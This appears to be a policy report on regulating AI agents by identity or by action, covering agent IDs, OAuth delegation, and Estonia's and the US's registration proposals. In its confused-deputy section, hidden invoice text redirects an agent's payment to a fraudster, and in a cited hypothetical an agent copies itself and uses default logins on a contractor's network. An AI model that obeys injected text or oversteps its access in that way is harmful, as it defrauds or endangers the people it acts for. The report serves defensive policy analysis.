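# Regulating AI agents by who they are or by what they do

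## Two places to put a rule on an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems or people, with little human direction at each step. Unlike a chatbot that only explains an invoice, an agent can log in to the bank and pay it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that companies and individuals already use agents to write software, conduct business and handle everyday errands. An agent's mistakes are also actions. When a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

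A government that wants to limit such harm can regulate the actor, by requiring that the agent or the person behind it be identified, registered or licensed. It can also regulate the act, by requiring a check on a particular payment or phone call, whoever makes it. Governments and researchers disagree about how much to rely on each approach. Laws aimed at the large companies that develop the underlying models are a separate matter.

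### An invoice and fifty phone calls

The owner of a heating firm with eight employees might tell an AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 4,000 euros and then phone 50 customers to offer them a maintenance contract.

The firm is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. The deployer is the software company that runs the agent for this firm and many others. (The EU's AI Act defines a deployer differently, as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in their work, which would include the heating firm.) The bank and the phone carrier are relying parties, meaning they must each decide whether to deal with the agent. Every customer who picks up the phone must also make that decision, in a small way.

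The point of effect is where an act changes something outside the agent. For the invoice, it is the bank's payment system when the bank executes the transfer. For the calls, it is the phone network. Until then, the agent has only prepared something, and anyone who can refuse the act at the point of effect can still prevent the harm.

An identity-based rule depends on who or what is acting. An action-based rule applies to a specific act, whoever performs it. Applied to the heating firm, rules of each kind might look like this:

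| Rule | What it requires | Of whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Proof of which agent this is and for whom it acts | The deployer supplies it; the bank and carrier check it | When the agent first contacts the bank or carrier, or at every contact |
| Registration | An entry in an official list | The deployer, or the firm | Before the first job, with updates after changes |
| Licence | Permission from an authority, which can withdraw it | The deployer, or the firm | Before the first job, and for as long as the agent works |
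| Action-based rule on payments | A match between the supplier's name and the account; the owner's approval above a set amount | The bank | Before it executes the transfer |
| Action-based rule on calls | The customer's consent to sales calls; permitted hours; a notice that the voice is artificial | The firm and the deployer, with the carrier blocking suspect calls | Before and during each call |

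The identity-based rules cover the agent as a whole. The action-based rules apply 51 times, once to the transfer and once to each call, and most of them would apply equally if the owner did the work by hand. Each kind leaves a gap. An agent properly registered under identity-based rules can still pay a forged invoice, and a bank that blocks the payment under action-based rules may not know whom to pursue.

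A rule is identity-based if it depends on who is acting, regardless of where it is applied. For example, a know-your-customer check requires a bank to establish who its customer is before serving them. The check takes place at the bank, where the payment also takes effect, but its result would be the same whatever the customer wanted to pay for.

Identification, registration and licensing differ considerably in burden and force, though people often conflate them. Identification tells a relying party whom it is dealing with, for instance through an agent identifier, a unique string that refers to the agent. It requires no approval and by itself prevents nothing. Registration puts the agent or its provider on an official list so that an authority knows who is active, and it may or may not require approval. Licensing is the most restrictive of the three, because acting without a licence is itself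 an offence and the holder can lose the licence.

A proposal's label doesn't reliably show what kind of rule it is. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed three tiers of "registration" for agents, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The basic tier assigns an agent a unique identifier, which comes close to plain identification. The full tier adds a surety bond, a financial guarantee that licensing authorities commonly demand. But unlike a ban on unlicensed agents, the proposal relies largely on the offer of legal protection to get deployers to register.

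Existing law does not settle the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but not necessarily as high-risk systems, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. They also argue that rules built around a discrete model or system will probably miss dangers that arise once an agent is working in a real setting. That is a reason to regulate agents by what they do, though it leaves open whether rules about single acts are enough.

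### The same argument in finance

Financial regulators have had a version of this dispute since the 2008 crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave a new body of US regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, two tools against dangers from large financial firms that are not banks. The council can designate a single firm, which then comes under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It can also recommend that other agencies tighten the rules on an activity for every firm engaged in it, but the agencies don't have to comply.

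Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, complained that imprecise terms had marred the debate, and proposed to sort rules by what they constrain. An activity-based rule constrains one activity, and the regulator sets it by looking at that activity alone. Examples include operational standards for payment services that apply regardless of what else the provider does, and some limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities inside one firm. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it ties how the bank funds itself to how risky its lending is, and a regulator couldn't set it by looking at only one of the two.

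They would regulate an activity if it can fail even when the firms performing it do not, and if a rule on that activity alone can make it safer. They would regulate a firm if its failure would make the activity fail too. In finance, they think regulating the firm is often the better choice. Leverage (investing with borrowed money) and liquidity mismatch (owing money that creditors can demand at once, while holding assets that are slow to sell) both come from combining activities, and both are root causes of financial crises.

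Fernando Restoy, then chairman of the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, argued that the choice between entity-based and activity-based rules should depend on the policy goal. *Regulating fintech* (2021) argues that two lenders can make identical loans and pose different risks, since one may be lending its own money and the other its depositors'. Restoy therefore wanted entity-based rules for financial stability and competition, but saw no apparent reason for consumer protection or anti-money-laundering rules to treat two providers of the same service differently.

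Critics of activity-only regulation usually cite the insurer AIG. One part of the group sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on securities. If the securities lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell, the buyers could demand cash as collateral. Another part lent out securities in exchange for cash, which it had to return when a borrower ended the deal. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) describes how Goldman Sachs and other swap buyers demanded increasing amounts of collateral from September 2007, eventually forcing AIG to raise $75 billion. As AIG's weakness became clear during 2008, the securities borrowers also ended their deals. These demands for cash led to the largest bailout of a private firm in US history.

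A regulator could have set sensible, separate cash reserves for AIG's swaps and its securities lending and still missed the danger that both groups of creditors would run at once, for the same reason. Kress and colleagues add that nobody can list the risky activities in advance, because short-term borrowing can take almost unlimited forms. In an earlier essay, *The Case Against Activity-Based Financial Regulation* (2017), Kress doubted that regulators in the mid-2000s would have identified credit default swaps as a risk, though a firm as large and entangled as AIG would have been easier to spot.

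A good reply is that some crises have no large firm at the centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which more than 1,000 smaller institutions failed. Special supervision of a few very large firms would not have reached them. Designating firms for special supervision also means that one firm carries heavy duties while a fairly similar competitor carries none, and risky business may move to the competitor.

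Firms can also evade either kind of rule, by changing who acts or what they do. Regulators like activity-based rules because a firm cannot escape them by operating under a different charter. But *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (Kress et al., 2018) points out that a firm can often escape them by altering the activity.

That is the main argument for using both, and Borio and colleagues and Kress and colleagues all make it. The remaining dispute in Washington is mostly about which to use first. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four firms, including AIG, but none was still designated by October 2018. The council's 2019 guidance put activity-based measures first, and its 2023 guidance dropped that priority. Its *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposes to restore it and allow designation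 only where activity-based measures fall short and only after a cost-benefit analysis. *Comment to FSOC* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen and two allied groups, objects that this would make dangerous firms harder to designate. The council was still working on the final text in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

Finance offers well-developed arguments about the two approaches, but this council's record provides little evidence of how they compare in practice. Designation had some effect. Kress notes that AIG and GE Capital, two of the four designated companies, shrank substantially before the council released them. But the council's committee for designations did not meet in the five years that the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) reviewed, because nobody had selected a company for it to consider. By the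 end of the 2010s, the council had recommended only one new activity-based rule, for money market funds in 2012.

### What carries over to agents

The vocabulary of financial regulation does not fit AI agents exactly, because it describes how much of a firm the regulator takes into account, while the question for agents is whether a rule depends on the actor at all. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) counts a system as "activities-based" if providers need a licence for each line of business. For an agent, a licence to make payments is an identity-based rule, because its effect depends on who holds it. Similarly, Restoy classes money-laundering law as activity-based because it binds every provider of a service alike, yet much of what it requires is that the provider find out who the customer is.

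Activities that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, and this applies to AI agents even if they have no balance sheet. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a householder who lets an agent improve the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Some measure the network, others survey nearby access points, and one approves a new routing. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. A check at the contractor's end might well have stopped the final step, in which an agent entered default login details, but it would not have shown who started the process.

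A fraudster could hide something similar in errands like the heating firm's. Suppose one agent phones 50 people to coax out their account details, and a second agent makes modest payments from those accounts. The carrier sees only the calls and the bank sees only the transfers, so each agent could pass the check it faces. The natural way to connect the two is through the common principal behind them. This seems to be the best argument from finance for identity-based rules on agents.

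The savings and loan case also applies to AI agents, and it supports regulating them by what they do. If ten thousand small firms use the same agent and it misreads the same kind of invoice, no single firm is important enough to warrant a licence or an inspector. But a check at the banks would catch the error wherever it occurred.

Concerns about leverage and liquidity mostly don't apply to AI agents. The heating firm's agent has no depositors or creditors who might run, and if it crashes, the owner pays the invoice by hand. Borio and colleagues put entity-based rules at the core of financial regulation because of leverage and liquidity, so anyone who wants identity-based rules at the core for agents needs different reasons, such as tracing the culprit or linking scattered acts. The deployer is a partial exception. If a large share of small firms paid their bills through one company's agents,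 an outage there would stop those payments, and Restoy's argument for entity-based rules on the operational resilience of big technology companies would apply almost unchanged.

Financial regulators could also take the entity for granted, since a bank has a charter and an address. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. "Thin" identification ties each act to a human principal, much as know-your-customer checks do. "Thick" identification tells one agent from another as an actor with stable goals, which an authority would need to penalise the agent itself. Thin identification would be enough to fine the heating firm, but barring only the agent that misbehaved, and not its copies or neighbours, requires thick identification. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run, with property that a court could take away. Such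 a company would have a balance sheet, and if it could borrow, some of the concerns about leverage in finance would apply to it too.

Four criteria help compare the two kinds of rule for agents. Enforceability is whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it, which for the forged invoice means stopping the transfer or finding the person who sent the agent. Evasion is how easily a determined principal can get around the rule by swapping the agent or changing the act. Privacy is about what the rule requires others to learn and store. A register may hold the owner's name, while someone checking sales calls may need to know what each of the 50 customers agreed to. Cost to innovation is the expense and delay for people who build or use agents. A licence imposes these before the agent makes its first call, while a bank's check spreads them over every payment, including those that were never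 in doubt.

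## How an agent identifier is issued and checked

Registers and licences both depend on identification, since an authority can't bar an agent that nobody can recognise. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, gave the first full account of how identification could work for AI. Their ID contains an identifier and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone decide how to deal with the agent. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets an inspector look up that plane's repairs and incidents.

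For the heating firm, the deployer would issue the ID. When the owner sets the agent to work on the invoice, the deployer's software generates a string with two parts, one shared by every copy of the system and one unique to this run. It adds the attributes and signs the result. The agent sends the ID to the bank with its request, and the bank checks the signature, reads the attributes and decides whether to go ahead.

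Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an identifier's attributes include a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or were created by it. They do not list the owner's name, and they think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, perhaps with only government authorities able to see it.

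### What the identifier refers to

The ID belongs to an instance of an AI system. Chan and colleagues define an instance as a context window (the text the model is working from) together with the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. If the owner of the heating firm opens a new session for the 50 phone calls, the calls come from a different instance than the one that made the payment. Separate IDs are useful because two instances of the same system can behave differently, for example if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker takes over one of the sessions.

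Existing identifiers are coarser than agent identifiers. A user account doesn't distinguish between the agents that one person runs. An API token, the string a program uses to access an online service, usually works at only one service, so a bank and a phone carrier couldn't tell from their tokens that they were dealing with the same agent. Deployers also don't always know when a new instance is created. Someone who combines the answers of two commercial agents in a program at home has created a third agent that neither deployer can see.

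The word "identity" can also refer to other things. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the agent as configured with instructions and tools, the process running on a particular server, and the authority a principal has delegated. Which of these matters depends on the purpose. A developer recalling a faulty model needs to know which agents use it. An engineer trying to stop a runaway copy needs to identify its process, since thousands may be running with the same configuration. A bank trying to recover its money needs to identify the principal.

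Engineers are still working out how to issue and check agent identifiers. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how login standards have blurred the difference between a program and one running copy of it. Flanagan adds that a service may not need an identity at all, because it can sometimes check that an agent has permission without learning who granted that permission.

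### Signing and checking the ID

Anyone can copy an ID string, so the deployer issuing it has to sign it with a private key. Only that key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key that the deployer publishes. The check fails if even one character of the ID has changed.

Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a relying party can trust an ID. An attacker can break three of them, and existing technology offers a defence in each case.

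| Condition | Attack | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID that arrives is the one its author created | Tampering: changing the ID on its way to the bank | An encrypted connection, like the one between a browser and a secure website |
| The claimed author really is the author | ID spoofing: inventing an ID and claiming that a known deployer issued it | A digital signature, with a trusted third party vouching for the key |
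| The ID belongs to the instance that presents it | Instance spoofing: using a genuine ID for a different agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and the particular message |
| The relying party trusts the author | None listed | None; Chan and colleagues leave this question aside |

If the bank skipped these checks, a thief could copy the ID of the heating firm's agent for their own agent, and the bank's records would point to the wrong firm. Chan and colleagues worry that innocent people may lack the resources or expertise to contest such a record, so they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

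Even when all four conditions hold, the attributes can be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card since the first version. An ID that linked to that card could have passed every check and still given the bank outdated information.

### Signed web requests

The furthest-developed IETF work on agents applies the same kind of signature to ordinary web traffic. Websites often recognise automated visitors by the name that the visiting software gives, which anyone can fake, or by its network address, which on a rented cloud server may reveal little about who is behind it. Meunier (2025) announced two drafts of an alternative in May 2025, along with a live demonstration. The current version is Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, whose authors work at the internet companies Cloudflare and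 Google. It works like this:

1. The agent's provider publishes its public key at a web address. That address is the identifier.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name or full address of the website it is visiting, and it has a limited lifetime, so a thief who intercepts it has little opportunity to reuse it.
3. The request includes the address where the website can find the public key.
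4. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. Until the check succeeds, the website must not base any decision on the claimed address.
5. The website can then recognise the agent on its next visit, and allow it, slow it down or block it.

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission for what it requests. The protocol also does not stop an operator from abandoning one address and setting up another, because it is meant to help honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish more about an agent, including its purpose and expected request rate.

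This identifier can cover many instances. If the deployer signs for all its customers from one address, a website that blocks that address because of one customer's agent also blocks the heating firm's agent.

### Showing that the owner gave permission

The bank also needs to know that the heating firm wanted the payment. The owner can most easily arrange this by giving the agent the bank password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common but bad habit. The bank then sees only the owner logging in, and nobody can later tell the owner's actions from the agent's.

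South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, calls this impersonation and wants to replace it with delegation. The white paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards organisation for online identity, builds on OAuth. Apps use this standard to request permission to read someone's calendar, for example. In the heating firm's case, the agent would send the owner to the bank's login page. The owner would log in and approve a specific kind of access, and the bank would issue the agent a token, a digital pass with limited scope and duration. The agent would present the token with each request and never see the password. If the token names both the owner and the agent, the bank can record that the agent made the payment on the owner's behalf.

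Tokens can also be stolen. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and NIST warns that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A newer technique, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, makes the agent prove each time it uses the token that it also holds a private key. A thief who has only the token can't use it to spend the heating firm's money.

South finds that OAuth works well within one organisation, or when a consumer connects an agent to a service and stays present while it works. It may fall short when an agent moves between organisations, works unattended for a long time or serves several people with different permissions. Asking the owner for approval more often only partly helps, because people who face thousands of requests start approving them by reflex. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired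 victim accepts one.

An agent that operates the bank's website by clicking and typing, as the owner would, uses no token and so bypasses the controls that OAuth places on programs. South therefore sees a need for separate ways to authenticate such agents, and signed web requests could roughly meet that need.

### Agents that create other agents

The heating firm's agent might pass the 50 phone calls to a second agent. The second agent should then get permission to call those customers but no access to the bank account. Otsuka and colleagues state as a general principle that each handover must narrow the permitted actions. They find that OAuth handles one handover well, but that no deployed standard lets a relying party verify a longer chain of handovers. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry the limits from one agent to the next.

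A chain of permissions shows what each agent may do. Investigators may also want to know where an agent came from, so Chan and colleagues propose that when one agent instance creates another, the new instance's ID be linked to the ID of the instance that created it. In their example, a user tells an agent to run phone scams. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each makes calls through a telephone service that records its ID with the call. When victims complain, the police can take the call records to the deployers, follow the links back to the original agent and find the user.

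Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit from linking IDs. The links may save the police time without making a new kind of investigation possible, since the police might also trace the sub-agents through their network addresses. The user can break the links by copying the text of one session into a new one, or by choosing a deployer that doesn't issue IDs. A deployer could look for suspiciously similar inputs from the same user, but that means monitoring what people write, and Chan and colleagues would reserve it for high-stakes uses.

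*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier, with a separate one for the person or organisation accountable for it. It also links each agent's actions. Every time the agent acts, the system produces a signed record that includes a digital fingerprint of the agent's previous record, so anyone who later deletes or alters a record leaves a visible break in the chain. In the heating firm's case, this could show which agent sent the 4,000 euros, who owned that agent and what decision had authorised the payment.

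### Withdrawing an identifier

If the agent malfunctions and starts flooding the bank with faulty requests, the bank can cancel its access, but that protects only the one bank. Chan and colleagues propose that each affected service report the agent's ID to the deployer, which could then see that several complaints concern the same agent and shut it down everywhere. This works only if the deployer responds, which it may not.

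With signed web requests, the provider withdraws a key by removing it from the published list. For a routine replacement, it publishes the new key next to the old one and removes the old one later. The web address stays the same, so websites still recognise the agent. But a website that has stored an earlier copy of the list may keep accepting a withdrawn key until it fetches the list again.

Permission must be revocable separately from identity, because an agent can keep its identity after its owner has withdrawn its access to a bank account. The bank can revoke the agent's access token or issue tokens that expire quickly. South points out that a long task may outlast its token, so the agent needs a way to renew the token without gaining more access than the task requires.

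Some designs never delete the identifier. Under Hood's draft, a registry marks the agent as revoked but does not give its identifier to another agent. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) goes further and compares an identity to a birth certificate, which no one can revoke. Its structure is borrowed from internet domain names, with competing registrars that enrol agents and operators that keep the master databases. The system ties an identity to a physical security chip where one is available, so someone who wants a hundred identities at the higher trust levels needs a hundred devices. If a chip is lost or compromised, the system can revoke the link to that chip and keep the agent's history, which is useful to investigators because they usually start work after the harm.

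### When to require an ID

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, starting with services that let an agent directly affect the world. Their examples are large financial transactions and contact with people by phone, through online messages or on sites that hire people for small tasks. The heating firm's agent would do both in one morning, though its 4,000-euro transaction may not count as large.

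Services that check IDs would still serve agents without them, perhaps limiting how many requests those agents can make. A strict requirement could shut out people who run agents on their own computers and have no deployer to issue an ID, or force them to use a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service to issue IDs to these people, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get security certificates.

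A limit on requests would be more useful against the phone calls than against the payment. A scammer who can make only two calls an hour would earn much less, but a thief may need only one transfer. Chan and colleagues seem aware of this, since their phone scam example suggests that the telephone service could refuse access to any agent without an ID.

### What is in use and what is still a draft

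Companies can already buy or build much of what a simple case needs. The parts that would connect agents across organisations are less mature.

| Technology | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives an agent limited access on someone's behalf | In use |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running process a short-lived credential | In use inside companies |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Ties a token to a private key | Available |
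| Signed web requests | Let a website recognise an agent's published key | IETF working-group draft, with some implementations |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry limits on authority through a chain of agents | In development |
| Agent credentials from FIDO, an industry group for secure login | Tie a consumer's agent to the consumer | Early work |
| Drake's and Hood's systems | Give agents permanent identifiers and records | Individual IETF drafts |
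| Instance IDs with ancestor links | Identify one session and its relatives | Research proposal |

An IETF draft is not a standard, and each version lapses after at most six months. Drake and Hood each submitted a draft as an individual, and the versions from April and June 2026 expired on 31 October and 3 December. The draft on signed web requests has more backing, because an IETF working group has adopted it and intends it to become a standard.

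Even the mature tools are not yet the norm. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which make it hard to tell one agent's actions from another's.

NIST aims to encourage better practice but has not yet produced a guide for agents. The draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presented the idea in February. NIST (2026) invited comments on the paper until 2 April, including on how to control prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

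The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, plans to build a demonstration with commercial products and publish the lessons. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, says the project concerns agents in enterprise settings. A bank dealing with an unknown customer's agent has a harder task because it has little control over how that agent gets its identity. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as potential and asks for comments. ("SI", for "super intelligence", replaces "AI" on much of the page.) NIST (2026) finalised more general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the agency's series of blog posts on agents in October.

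### The confused deputy

A bank can correctly carry out every identity check on an agent and still pay a thief. Suppose a fraudster alters the supplier's emailed invoice, using white text on a white background to tell any AI agent reading it that the supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The heating firm's agent uses the new number and sends the 4,000 euros to the fraudster.

The agent's ID is genuine, arrived intact, and belongs to this instance, and the bank trusts the deployer that issued it. The owner gave the agent permission to pay invoices. The fraudster hasn't used any of the three attacks on IDs.

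In computer security, this problem is known as the "confused deputy", a term the programmer Norm Hardy used in 1988 to describe a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user without access to those records told the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The computer had checked that the compiler could write there, but the compiler was using its own permission to carry out the user's request.

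The heating firm's agent is in a similar position because it has the firm's permission to spend money and reads text from people without that permission. The fraudster needs no password or token, only a way to get the agent to read an invoice. An AI agent may also be easier to confuse than a compiler, because the owner's instructions and the invoice both reach it as text, and it has to work out which to obey.

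Otsuka and colleagues conclude that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The identifier helps investigators after the fraud, but it leads them to the heating firm, which is the victim. To find the fraudster, they would have to start with the account that received the money.

The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to tie permission to a specific object. The owner could approve a token for a single payment of 4,000 euros to the supplier's known account, rather than one for paying invoices in general. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that supports permissions this detailed. The agent might still be fooled by the white text, but the bank would refuse the transfer because the account didn't match. This works only if the account number comes from somewhere other than the altered invoice. If the agent fills in the details from that invoice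 and the owner approves them without checking, the token will authorize a payment to the fraudster's account.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer or auditor inspect the running agent's history for prompt injection and add a certificate to the agent's ID if it finds none. The bank would then know something about the agent's current state as well as its origin. But the inspector would have to see the whole history, including whatever the heating firm had told the agent about its customers, and would have to detect an injection that the agent had missed.

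## Registers and licences for agents

An official list of agents can identify them or control which of them may act. The first kind of list tells others whose agent they are dealing with, but an agent can act without being on it. An agent must be on the second kind before it can act, so an authority can stop the agent by removing it from the list. Estonia is preparing a list of the first kind. A bill in the US Senate would create something much closer to the second, although both are called registration.

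### Estonia's agent code

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to give AI agents official "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), agents with codes could act for people, companies and organisations within set limits. An owner might let an agent view data but not change it, or prepare payments only up to a certain sum. Michal, also quoted in Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents 'Personal Identification Codes'*, did not want people to have to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* called the plan the first concrete government proposal of its kind.

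By October Estonia's plan had been scaled back. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft law under which the state would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, so that authorities could look up on whose behalf an agent is acting. At first only individuals could register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further.

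Under the June plan, a business like the heating firm could have registered its agent and capped payments at, say, 5,000 euros, but under the October draft it can't register at all. The owner, as a private person, could register one agent, but if separate agents pay the invoices and make the phone calls, one of them would have no code.

Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments on the draft. It called the proposal incomplete and contradictory, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, argued that registration alone does not make an agent secure. The agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign that is about as strong as the ID card or phone-based systems Estonians use. If people gave broad authority to agents with weaker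 protection, he warned, overall security could fall.

Ansper's point about proof is hard to dispute, because anyone who learns a bare code can copy it, just as they could copy an unsigned agent ID. A bank that receives such a code knows only that somebody sent it. Estonia's data protection regulator has also questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*.

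Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply answers the fear that Estonia was about to recognise AI agents as persons. It does not answer Ansper's objection, because an agent that logs in with its owner's password and leaves out the code will still look like its owner.

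Vahtras's own example shows how little a code can do by itself. The minister argued that the state needs to regulate agents because they can already buy a flight and choose the seat, and users may give them credit card details to do so. A code would help an airline see whose agent had bought the ticket, but it wouldn't protect the card details.

Other Estonian work is closer to the original promise of limited powers. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a project to help public services verify an agent's authority and trace its actions. ComplexDiscovery reports that an Estonian working group has gone further and argued that an agent's limits should be built into the systems that receive its actions. A spending cap has to work that way. The state can record that the heating firm's agent may spend up to 5,000 euros, but the bank must have that figure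 and refuse a payment of 5,001.

The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the deadline. No ministry did, but the cabinet still approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). The bill still needs a vote in parliament, the Riigikogu.

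Registration would be optional, and nobody would need a code to use an agent, so deleting someone's code would not seem to stop the agent from operating.

### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants registration to give AI agents access to large online platforms. His *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released on 29 June, would give people a right to let an agent act for them on these platforms. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Online shops, social networks, personal finance services and AI services can qualify. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface through which an agent can shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the user.

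Before an agent can use that interface, its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The provider is usually what this report calls the deployer, but the definition also covers people who run an agent only for themselves, so someone who builds a shopping agent at home would have to register too. The draft does not list what a provider must file. The FTC could set standard terms and accept self-attestation (the provider's own statement that it meets them).

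*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide by Senator Mark Warner's office to the draft bill, explains that only registered agents could reach the platforms. The aim is to keep out malicious software that poses as a helpful tool. The guide's example is the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

Self-attestation could undermine that aim. The draft gives the FTC, or a certifier it recognises, up to 180 days to evaluate a registration, and does not clearly require the provider to wait for the result. If the FTC accepted self-attestation, a malicious provider could lie on the form and collect data for months before anyone checked. A licensing authority would normally examine the applicant first. However, the FTC could set special terms for sensitive areas, including how much access an agent may have, and if these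 were strict enough, the register would work much like a licence.

Registration also imposes duties on the agent. It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It may use personal data only as far as the service requires, and never for advertising or profiling. It must keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

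For a shopping agent, the duty of loyalty would matter most. Warner's office suggests that a provider might still earn money from affiliate links, where a shop pays for each customer the agent sends, as long as the agent does not put that income ahead of the customer's interests. Someone would have to judge whether the agent had recommended a more expensive boiler because it was better or because the shop paid a commission. The records would help, though a record of the agent's actions may not reveal much about its reasons.

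Another duty bars an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission. The second agent must then meet the same duties as the first. This would stop a user's instructions from passing through several companies without the user's knowledge. It would also mean more requests for approval, which people tend to grant without reading.

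#### Certification and removal

The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies instead of inspecting every provider itself. These bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the law and periodically assess agents against them. A certified provider would have a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so anyone who accused it of a breach would have to produce evidence to rebut that presumption.

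A certifier may not belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but a certifier could still qualify if all its revenue came from fees paid by the agent industry. It would then have some reason to be lenient, since providers could switch to another certifier.

The FTC could strike a provider off the register if the provider or one of its agents violated the duties. The provider would then lose access to the platforms' interfaces for all its agents, including those that had done nothing wrong. Platforms could themselves refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. A platform that refused an agent on security or privacy grounds would have to report the reason to the FTC, and the provider would get time to fix the problem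 and could appeal.

The draft says a platform "may" refuse an unregistered agent but does not expressly require it to. Platforms would probably want to check anyway, and the draft directs NIST to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration. Still, the legal duty falls on the provider, and a platform that let an unregistered agent in would not obviously break the law.

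#### The bill as introduced

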